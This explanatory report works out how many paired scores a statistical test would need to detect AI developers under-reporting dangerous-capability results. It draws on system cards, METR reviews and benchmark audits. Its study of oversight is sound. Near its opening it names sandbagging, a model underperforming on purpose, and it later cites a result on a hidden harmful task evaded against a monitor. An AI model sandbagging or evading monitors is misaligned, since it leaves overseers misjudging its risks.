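# Sample sizes and statistical power of bias tests on AI developers' evaluation reports

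## What would a bias test look for, and what does statistical power mean here?

A bias test on AI developers' evaluation reports checks statistically whether the scores that companies publish for their own models are systematically too low or too high. An evaluation report, usually titled a system card, model card or risk report, is a document in which a developer publishes a model's test results. A release is one model that the developer has made public or put into use, with its own evaluation report. A score is one model's result on one evaluation, in percentage points unless stated otherwise. Developers sell the models they report on, so outsiders have a reason to check the scores for bias. How well the test can detect bias depends largely on how many scores there are and how noisy they are.

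Some scores measure ordinary skills, such as programming or answering science questions. Others come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer networks, or carry out AI research on its own. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, that developers use the results to support important claims about a model's risk but often omit basic details of method. Their checklist includes four things that anyone running a bias test would also want: the number of test items, a measure of uncertainty, the exact model version, and how the testers got the model to perform.

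Developers attach consequences to these tests through safety frameworks, which set out in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without stronger safeguards. A threshold is the level at which those consequences begin. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The simplest assessment in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares a new model with one the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can infer that it is acceptable too. If it does not, the developer may have to test for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as laboratory work, or have novices act out part of an attack with and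 without the model's help. A low score on the cheap test can therefore save a company the cost of both the safeguards and the harder tests.

A model's score also depends on elicitation, which is everything testers do to get its best performance, including prompts, tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Elicitation also covers the harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs it through a task. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute treats good elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating what models can do.

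Under-reporting means publishing scores below what the model achieves when tested competently, whether or not anyone intends it. This can happen without anyone falsifying a number. A team in a hurry may use a poor harness, or a developer may test only a version with its safeguards switched on, which McCaslin and colleagues list as a known form of selective testing. The model itself may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies do elicit their models' capabilities too weakly, and that they share too little for outsiders to tell how much this matters. That lack of information is a large part of the statistical problem.

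### Two incentives that pull in opposite directions

Companies have a commercial incentive to look strong on the benchmarks they advertise, since high scores attract customers and investors. There is some sign of this in *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a SPAR research-fellowship project, where developers' scores were on average 5.0 points higher than independent ones.

The incentive reverses on tests tied to a threshold. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far below the next threshold, or if they had passed it and the required stronger safeguards were in place. Only the second route was expensive. Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one of the company's justifications was that it had a reason not to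 declare a higher threshold reached, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The rewritten policy still contains thresholds that would call for heightened safeguards, but they are now part of its recommendations for the whole industry.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes AI developers as having a structural conflict of interest. The company that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. McCaslin and colleagues recall worse examples from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

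None of this is evidence that AI developers shade their scores. Some have published results that went against their interests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An incentive can also affect how a developer interprets a score, rather than the score itself. Anthropic says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of the policy's rewrite, that it found pre-set capability levels far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. When a level is that ambiguous, a developer could publish an accurate score and interpret it generously, and no test of the scores would detect that.

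The two incentives sometimes apply to the same benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum lists GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, among the benchmarks that developers use to judge relative risk. Companies also advertise their results on both. A bias test on GPQA could find a bias near zero because no developer skewed its results, or because the two incentives roughly cancelled out. Evaluations that no company would want to advertise are a better place to look for under-reporting, though independent parties run them less readily.

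### What a test can compare

There are two families of bias test. One compares each published score with a reference score, meaning an independent party's score for the same model on the same evaluation. The gap is the developer's score minus the reference score, so under-reporting makes the gap negative on average. The research group Epoch AI has published a small test in this family. It took one leading model from each of eight developers, set the reported GPQA Diamond score against its own run, and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. (For Mistral's model it used another evaluator's figure, which the company had endorsed.)

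A reference score is also a measurement, and the two parties seldom test in quite the same way. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows that even for a simple multiple-choice evaluation, published testing programs differ in the wording of the prompt and in the default temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Testing methods can differ far more on long tasks with tools. The elicitation spread is the standard deviation of the gaps between the two parties' scores that comes from eliciting the model differently. These differences can hide a real bias, or look like one if one party is consistently better at elicitation.

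The other family of tests needs no reference scores and looks for suspicious patterns in the reported scores alone. For example, a bunching test (also called a caliper test) checks whether too many results fall just on the favourable side of a threshold.

### Power, by way of a coin

Suppose someone suspects that a coin lands heads too often. The null hypothesis, the possibility that the test is meant to rule out, is that heads come up half the time. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives 50 heads on average, but the count varies by chance. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of this variation. For the share of heads in 100 tosses, it is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100, or 5 percentage points, so 53 heads is no reason to suspect the coin.

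The tester therefore fixes a cut-off before tossing. With a cut-off of 59 heads or more, the test would flag a fair coin as biased 4.4% of the time, which is its false-positive rate. Lowering the cut-off to 58 would raise the rate to 6.7%, above the customary limit of 5%.

Now suppose the coin is biased and lands heads 60% of the time. It will reach 59 heads in about 62% of such experiments. Power is the probability that a test detects a bias of a given size when that bias exists, so the power here is about 62%, and the tester misses the bias in the other 38% of experiments. With only twenty tosses, the cut-off has to be 15 heads to keep the false-positive rate under 5%, and the biased coin reaches it about one time in eight. A result of "no significant bias" after twenty tosses would therefore be very weak evidence that the coin is fair.

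One can also fix the number of tosses and calculate the minimum detectable bias, which is the smallest bias the test would detect with 80% power. For 100 tosses it is about 12 percentage points, equivalent to a coin that lands heads about 62% of the time.

In a bias test, each evaluation can be treated as a coin toss that lands heads when the developer's score is below the reference score. If both parties test equally well and neither skews its results, about half the tosses should land heads. This count ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, and a test that uses the gap sizes can usually work with fewer scores.

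### The formula and the convention

The number of independent observations that a test needs is:

n = (z for the false-positive rate + z for power)² × variance ÷ bias²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation of a single observation. Each z is a distance along the bell curve, measured in standard errors. To limit false positives to 5% in a one-sided test, the cut-off must be 1.645 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to pass that cut-off 80% of the time, the true bias must be a further 0.842 standard errors out, or about 2.49 in total. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √n, so squaring and rearranging gives the formula. *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model*, a course note from the Swedish university Chalmers, has the same expression for a two-sided test.

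The convention from here on is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The multiplier is then (1.645 + 0.842)², or about 6.18:

n ≈ 6.18 × variance ÷ bias²

For the coin, the variance is 0.25 and the bias is 0.10, which gives 155 tosses. *Sample sizes required*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, has a slightly more precise formula that accounts for the biased coin's smaller variance. It gives 153 tosses, or 163 with a correction for the number of heads always being a whole number. These differences are too small to matter here. The size of the bias matters a great deal because the formula squares it. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time has half the bias and needs 619 tosses, four times as many. Halving the bias again raises the number to nearly 2,500.

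The same arithmetic works in score points. An exercise in WISE's *Power*, a university statistics tutorial, uses a one-sided 5% test on 25 cases, with a true difference of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. The test's power is 80%, and the formula also gives 25 cases for that power. If the cases were gaps between developers' scores and reference scores, 25 independent gaps would give an 80% chance of detecting an average under-reporting of 5 points. Detecting an average of 2.5 points with the same power would take 99 gaps.

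A one-sided test suits a suspicion of bias in a particular direction, here under-reporting. It also needs fewer observations, since a two-sided test at the same 5% level has a multiplier of 7.85 and needs 27% more. However, the tester must choose the direction before seeing the data and cannot detect over-reporting. At the 5% level, someone who ran the test separately on 20 honest developers would expect to wrongly accuse one of them.

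The observations in a bias test are reported scores, not the questions within an evaluation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the two-sided formula to the questions within one evaluation and finds that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 969 questions. Adding questions makes a single score more precise, but a bias test is meant to detect a habit of reporting, which is visible only across many scores. A developer's scores are seldom independent, because one team produces them all with one set of methods. This correlation multiplies the number of scores needed by a factor called the design effect.

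Statistical power limits what Epoch AI's null result can show. The standard errors of Epoch AI's own scores ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points. Even with a one-sided test and no noise in the developers' figures, the comparison for any single model would have had 80% power only against a bias of about 5 to 8 points. The result is good evidence against gross distortion on that benchmark, but each of the eight tests would most likely have missed a consistent bias of 2 or 3 points. Pooling the models would have been more sensitive.

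*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI evaluations, calls for evaluators to justify their sample sizes and state the smallest effect they could detect. But a search in early December 2026 found no published power analysis of a test for under-reporting by AI developers. The closest is in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether AI models that grade medical answers favour their own. It gives a sample size of about 119 paired observations for detecting a bias of 0.3 standard deviations with a two-sided 5% test and 90% power. The formula gives 117 for those settings and 69 under the convention used here, so sample sizes from different studies can be compared only after checking their settings. Like those for the coin, the sample sizes and minimum detectable biases from here on are original calculations unless the text names a source.

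## How large an under-reporting should a test be built to find?

The sample-size formula divides by the square of the bias, so a test built to find a bias of 2 points needs 25 times as many scores as one built to find 10. Nobody knows how much developers under-report, or whether they do at all, so the planner has to use indirect evidence to decide how large a bias to plan for. The planner can look at the few cases in which the same model has two very different scores on roughly the same evaluation, and can consider how large an error would change a decision about safeguards.

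### Three large gaps from 2024 and 2025

The widest of these gaps comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta released in 2024. Meta's researchers concluded from the low scores that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the test conditions were unrealistically hard. Meta had given the models a program's source code and required a single answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let models reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and use a debugger. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 5% in Meta's paper on the tests of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. With these changes, it scored 71% with one attempt and 100% with ten.

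Critics have cited this as a case of Meta underestimating its own models, but GPT-4 Turbo is OpenAI's. The case shows how far a weak method can understate a score, and very little about how Meta reports on its own products. (Meta kept the method for the next version of the benchmark, and listed the lack of tools and reasoning as a limitation.)

The gain also varied a great deal. Twenty attempts under Meta's original method raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only from 2% to 20%, so most of its total gain came from the tools and the reasoning. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited from them, scoring 21% with the tools and 19% without over twenty attempts. One extra sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a vulnerability and exploit it raised its score from 26% to as much as 72%. An outsider therefore can't correct for weak elicitation by adding a fixed number of points.

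A higher score can also be the less accurate one. On a second group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo reached 76% with tools and twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the problems had an unintended easy solution. When they removed it, the score fell to 55%.

The RE-Bench case does concern a developer's report on its own models. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, built RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning. Anthropic ran a modified version of four of them for the system card of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. A score of 0% matches the starting solution given to the model, and 100% matches a human expert's solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 24%. The blog post mentioned earlier, which accuses companies of eliciting too weakly, gives Anthropic's score for the previous model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which Anthropic calls "Claude 3.5 Sonnet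 (new)", as 21%. According to the post, METR had already got that model to 51% on those tasks. The 30-point gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was about ten times the 3-point improvement that Anthropic measured from one model to the next.

Anthropic said that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's, and that it hoped to reduce those differences. The post's author suspected worse elicitation, but conceded elsewhere that METR reported its results in a complicated way, which might explain part of the gap. Chance may also explain some of it, since Anthropic ran only four trials on one of the tasks.

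The same post describes how Google DeepMind recalculated one of its own scores. The company first reported about 0.15 on its only evaluation of AI research and development, counting one attempt. It later allowed several attempts and got about 0.72. If 0.15 were a plain success rate on equally hard tasks, eight independent attempts would raise it to 0.73. Neither figure was false, but a one-attempt score measures how reliable a model is, while a score over several attempts is closer to what a persistent user could get out of it. The second is usually more relevant for judging danger. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model solved it in one of ten tries, because it thought developers could probably improve such a model easily.

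Developers are inconsistent about how many attempts they give a model, even within one document. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic allowed the model up to thirty attempts on most cyber challenges but averaged over single attempts on software engineering. A company trying to make its model look weak would have had no reason to allow so many attempts on the cyber tests.

The models in all three cases are several generations old. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 97% on the full set of seven tasks, scored pass or fail, so better elicitation could raise that score by at most 3 percentage points.

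None of the cases shows intent, and they surely overstate the typical gap, because people picked them for being striking. The blog post calls its own examples cherry-picked. Suppose two honest testers compare 100 scores, and the gaps between them average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest shortfall among the 100 would average about 25 points. A 30-point shortfall found by searching many reports is therefore weak evidence of habitual under-reporting. The DeepMind and CyberSecEval gaps, at 57 and 95 points, are too large to dismiss in this way, but the test rules changed in both cases. On GPQA, where the rules differ much less, Epoch AI found no significant gap for any of eight developers.

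Evaluators can also underestimate AI capabilities without a motive such as protecting a product. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. The median paper tested a model that trailed the best one then available by more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's capability index. Only about a fifth of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor say they are not alleging bad faith. Testing an old model is a different fault from scoring a new one too low.

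### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026

Recent cases concern wording and missing evidence more than scores. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at double the rate of progress before AI assistance. METR also had access to the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

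METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

No bias test on scores would have caught this. The public sentence was true of the central estimate, and 1.97 is only 1.5% short of 2, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty. METR's estimate of the acceleration, from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, and Brinsa reports that other assumptions about task difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Nobody could have said with confidence whether the true figure was above or below 2. The public report left out the company's own doubt on that point, which is a serious omission so close to a threshold.

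Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers speed up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

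In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company had counted a missing answer in a survey about model use as a negative one. A single miscounted answer could as easily be careless as deliberate. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, partly because of its small sample, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes into account the changes METR expected Anthropic to make in response.

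Other reviews were more favorable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clearly represented. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, note that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, and redacted nothing. All of these findings concern Anthropic, and they exist because it let outsiders read its internal documents. A developer that refuses such access will have fewer known problems, so counting them is a poor guide to who under-reports most.

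### Three forms of under-reporting

A developer could produce an average bias of 2 points by lowering every score a little, lowering only the results that would cross a threshold, or leaving out the results it dislikes. The sample-size formula as it stands fits only the first case, a uniform shift.

**A uniform shift** would arise if, for example, a developer tested everything with the same mediocre harness. Every gap between its scores and the reference scores would move down by about the same amount, so the average gap would estimate the shift and the spread of the gaps would not change. The shift would be very hard to detect from the reported scores alone, because the developer's models would keep their ranking and look a little weaker than they are.

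However, a shift that changes over time can distort a trend. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's two explanations, either of which fits the trend. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

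**A threshold adjustment** happens when a developer reruns a test or tightens its scoring until a result that would have crossed a threshold falls below it. This leaves too many results just under the threshold and too few just over it. The developer reports its other results accurately, so the average gap barely moves. Suppose a developer lowers one score in ten by 10 points, and the gaps otherwise have a standard deviation of 10. The average gap is then −1 point, and the adjustments raise the variance from 100 to 109. By the formula, the test would need 674 scores, compared with 7 for a uniform shift of 10 points.

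A tester should look for this in the results near the threshold, since comparing averages is clearly the wrong method. The tester can do so only if the developer has said where the threshold is. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic withheld some of its thresholds and results for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons because it considered them sensitive.

A developer can **omit** results and still publish only accurate scores. The sign of omission is a gap in the record, such as an evaluation that disappears from the next report. According to the blog post on evaluation reports, Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not publish the results. Other gaps have good reasons. For example, Anthropic skipped its hardest cyber challenges for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the model had done poorly on the medium ones.

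Companies also seldom publish scores for models they have not released, which can affect what outsiders conclude. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

Comparing published scores with reference scores cannot detect missing scores. Someone would have to run the missing evaluations and see whether the developer's models do unusually well on them compared with other companies' models.

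One kind of omission does lower the published scores. A developer might run an evaluation twice, in two reasonable ways, and publish only the lower result. If the results are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lower of two is on average 2.8 points below the mean, and the lowest of three is 4.2 points below. Although the developer altered no scores, this would look almost the same in a paired comparison as a small uniform shift.

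### Why 2, 5 and 10 points

A bias matters most when it hides that a result crossed a threshold. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card is a useful example because Anthropic published several results with their thresholds. The distances in the last column are this report's own calculations.

| Evaluation | Result | Threshold | Distance in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing near-duplicate data (share of trials passed) | 13.3% (4 of 30) | 20% | 6.7 |
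| Long virology tasks | 69.7% | 80% | 10.3 |
| Planning a bioweapon with the model's help (Anthropic participants' average) | 57% | 80% | 23 |
| Hard software-engineering problems | 23% | 50% | 27 |
| Bioweapons knowledge (questions answered better than experts) | 51.5% (17 of 33) | 81.8% (27 of 33) | 30.3 |

If Anthropic had under-reported all of these by 10 points, it would have hidden one crossing, on the data task, and come within half a point of hiding a second, on the virology result. Under-reporting by 5 points would have hidden none. Chance could also produce a low score on the data task without any bias. A model with a true pass rate of 20% would pass four or fewer of 30 trials about 26% of the time.

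Ten points is therefore a reasonable size for a gross bias, one that could have changed a safety finding in a real report. A test that cannot detect a bias that large is of little use. However, one old report is weak evidence for an exact figure, and smaller biases matter more when a model's true score is close to a threshold.

The case for 5 points is based on the SPAR project's finding that developers' scores averaged 5.0 points above independent ones. If wanting to look capable can raise scores by about that much on advertised benchmarks, a test for under-reporting should be able to find an equally large effect in the other direction. The SPAR gap may reflect better elicitation rather than bias, but it would still indicate how large a systematic difference between two honest parties can be.

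The smallest bias worth looking for is about 2 percentage points, since ordinary corrections move scores by less. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered a published score on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, from 74.72% to 74.01% after a better check caught nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. A 2-point bias is no bigger than the standard error of a single score in Epoch AI's comparison, so detecting it would require many scores. Such a bias would seldom change a decision about safeguards, but a developer could produce it just by publishing the lower of two runs.

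If the gaps are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula gives a sample of 155 scores for a uniform bias of 2 points, 25 for 5 points and 7 for 10 points. The standard deviation is a placeholder, and the real one depends on how differently the two parties test. A test planned for a bias of 30 points or more, as in the famous cases, would need only one score, but anyone comparing the two documents would notice a bias that large and consistent.

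These sizes make sense only for scores in the middle of the scale. If a model truly scores 8%, its developer cannot under-report that score by 10 points, and a drop from 4% to 2% is a much bigger distortion than one from 54% to 52%. Where models still score near zero, counting how often the developer's score is the lower of the two, as in the coin example, would be better than averaging the gaps.

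## How many usable models, scores and releases do the published reports contain?

Developers have probably published a few hundred dangerous-capability scores since January 2025. That is more than the 155 needed to detect a 2-point bias if the gaps between published and reference scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but very few of the published scores have a matching reference score.

### Releases since January 2025

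The count below includes each release of a new language model for which the developer published a report covering biological, chemical, cyber or AI-research capabilities. Models that share a report count as one release, as with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the same underlying model with different safeguards). An addendum on a new model counts, but a revised report on an old model does not. The count excludes image and voice models.

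Anthropic has 18 releases by these rules, six in 2025 and twelve between January and October 2026. The dates up to June 2026 come from the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *Anthropic's large language models*, and the later ones from the Transparency Hub, where Anthropic (2026) summarises its system cards.

OpenAI has published about 14 system or model cards. *Canonical Provider Documentation*, a list from the software vendor Ask Sage, includes cards for o3-mini, o3 (shared with o4-mini), gpt-oss, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's own pages supply nine more. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2 and refers to a card for GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra have separate cards. OpenAI's safety hub, *Deployment safety*, also lists cards for GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and two specialised models, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI published no formal card for GPT-4.1 Mini or GPT-4.1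 Nano.

For the other developers, the best inventory is by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It tabulates what each company discloses about one flagship model. The July 2025 edition, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), lists at least ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1. The counts in the last three rows below come from the late 2025 edition.

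| Developer | Releases counted | Count runs to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18 | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | 14 | autumn 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | late 2025 |
| xAI | 1 | late 2025 |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | 0 | late 2025 |

The total of 34 is rough. It undercounts Google DeepMind, because the Institute looked at only one model and Ask Sage lists a card for a later one, Gemini 3.5 Flash. It may overcount OpenAI, because an update to an old card sometimes repeats a conclusion without new scores.

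The published reports are still unevenly spread across developers. In June 2025, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight companies for Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and found nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek to show whether they had tested for biological risk. xAI published such results two months later, for Grok 4. A bias test that pooled every available report would mostly test Anthropic and OpenAI, and it could not detect bias in a developer that publishes nothing.

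Releases also differ in how much new data they add. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 5.5 only automated biology tests, without experts or human participants, because the model was not at the frontier. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was below the higher thresholds largely because the stronger Opus 5.5 was below them too. These are sensible ways to save effort, but a tester who counts every release as a full set of new results will overestimate how much data there is.

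### How many scores a report contains

The late-2025 table from the Future of Life Institute describes the tests in four flagship reports in enough detail to count them. The counts below exclude staff surveys, experts' written opinions and tests run by outside firms, and a suite of related tasks counts as one test. The last column counts the tests whose questions or tasks an outsider could obtain, at least on request. The sorting is this report's own, and borderline cases, such as the simulated networks that Anthropic built with Carnegie Mellon University, could change a figure by one or two.

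| Report | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Total | Obtainable by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 13 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An outsider could attempt about half of the 39 tests. xAI's report is the thinnest of the four and, in proportion, the easiest to check, because the company used only existing benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI ran more tests, but many of the additional ones are private.

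The public benchmarks are also less informative. Ho and Berg found that models scored close to the maximum on two of the three most common public biology benchmarks. They regarded the third, the Virology Capabilities Test, as much more informative about real risk.

If each report contains about ten test results, the reports for 34 releases would contain some 330. If outsiders could have tried to match five results per report, they could have tried about 170 in total. Both totals are probably too high, since developers test their smaller models less.

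The count depends heavily on what qualifies as one score. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has separate headings for six AI-research tasks, such as training a language model and writing a compiler, and for five categories of cyber challenge. With two public benchmarks, that makes 13 results, or four if each suite and each benchmark counts once. Results from one suite tend to rise and fall together, so the nine additional results add much less information than nine independent scores would.

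Thresholds and measures of uncertainty are scarcer than scores. Anthropic's public summaries for three of its latest releases (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) contain one dangerous-capability score each for the new model:

- Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic would expect about 85% from a model able to replace its research staff.
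- Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on the company's capability index.
- Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time at a hidden harmful task when the automated monitor could not read its reasoning.

Only the first of the three scores comes with a threshold, and none has an error bar, a number of test items or an independent score for the same test. The summaries also mention seven automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, three for Sonnet and four for Haiku, without giving figures for them. The full system cards contain more, but Anthropic does state sample sizes in these summaries for other kinds of test, such as 61 harmful coding requests run ten times each.

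The Opus 5.5 score is 29 points below its threshold, so even a gross bias of 10 points would not have hidden a crossing.

### What an outsider needs in order to repeat a test

Two scores make a pair only if both parties ran the same test, and tests with the same name can differ. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI's version differed from the one recommended by SecureBio, which built the test. OpenAI asked its models to pick a single correct answer and reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1. SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. It later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1.

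A tester who matched these scores by name would record gaps of +15 and +24 points, as if OpenAI had greatly inflated both results. The gaps come at least partly from the answer format, and the question sets also differed slightly. OpenAI stated in its report that it had used the single-answer format, but SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. On another benchmark, ProtocolQA, OpenAI replaced multiple choice with open-ended questions and explained the change clearly.

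Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report for some test, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation, showed an example question or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusion.

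Individual tests did worse than that combined record. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. For the virology test, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that the other two companies included.

The number of attempts is one of the details that matter most. According to a July 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic counted a cyber challenge as solved if Claude Opus 4 succeeded in any of 30 attempts, OpenAI allowed o3 12 attempts, and Google DeepMind and Meta did not mention the number. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a certain kind of challenge in 5% of single attempts would score 5% with one attempt, 46% with 12 and 79% with 30. An outsider who guessed the number wrongly could produce a gap between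 scores far larger than any bias worth looking for.

Some published details are useful only to people with special access. Anthropic and OpenAI ran many of these tests on "helpful-only" models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests and are not available to the public. Limited access can badly distort a reference score, as with Claude Fable 5. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) explains that automated filters look for requests about biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they catch. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal by default.

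An outsider who ran a biology benchmark on Fable 5 would therefore be measuring a mixture of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and refusals. The reference score would be too low, which would raise the gap and hide under-reporting. Only Anthropic-approved testers could run the same benchmark on Mythos 5.

Published scores and test descriptions can change. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected a score on an ordinary benchmark from 70.7% to 70.6% after publication. In the Opus 4.8 card, it changed a test's stated limit from one million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) to no limit. The change in score is trivial, but a mistaken token limit could lead an outsider to run a different test.

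For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves showing how performance changes with the amount of reasoning. It also warned that its figures for older models come from recent versions of those models and can differ slightly from those in earlier cards. A tester should choose which version of a report and which point on a curve to use before running the test, because choosing afterward makes it possible to pick whichever gives the desired result.

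### Scores that two parties have published

The June 2026 audit in *Evaluation Cards* provides the largest count of matching scores. It combined leaderboards, developers' reports and other public results into 49,865 pairs of one model with one benchmark. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of these pairs. Both the developer and an outside party had reported results for 180 pairs, or about one in 277.

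The 180 pairs exceed the 155 needed to find a 2-point bias, but the audit covers all kinds of benchmark, including general knowledge, mathematics and coding, where companies gain by looking strong. A low average gap across these benchmarks would be weak evidence about under-reporting on weapons tests. The pairs also lack settings needed to compare the scores properly. Developers had recorded none of the basic settings the audit looked for, such as temperature and maximum answer length, and outside evaluators had recorded 16.6% of them.

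Developer-only results were rare on safety benchmarks, at 0.8%, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. A missing score on a safety benchmark is therefore usually the developer's.

The audit also found 181 groups in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 of them (52%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. This 5% threshold makes no allowance for sampling error, so some of the differences may not reflect misreporting. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, near the top of the range in Epoch AI's comparison, two honest testers' scores will differ by more than 5 points about 24% of the time. Different prompts and tools would make such differences more common. The threshold also doesn't show whether a developer's score is too high or too low.

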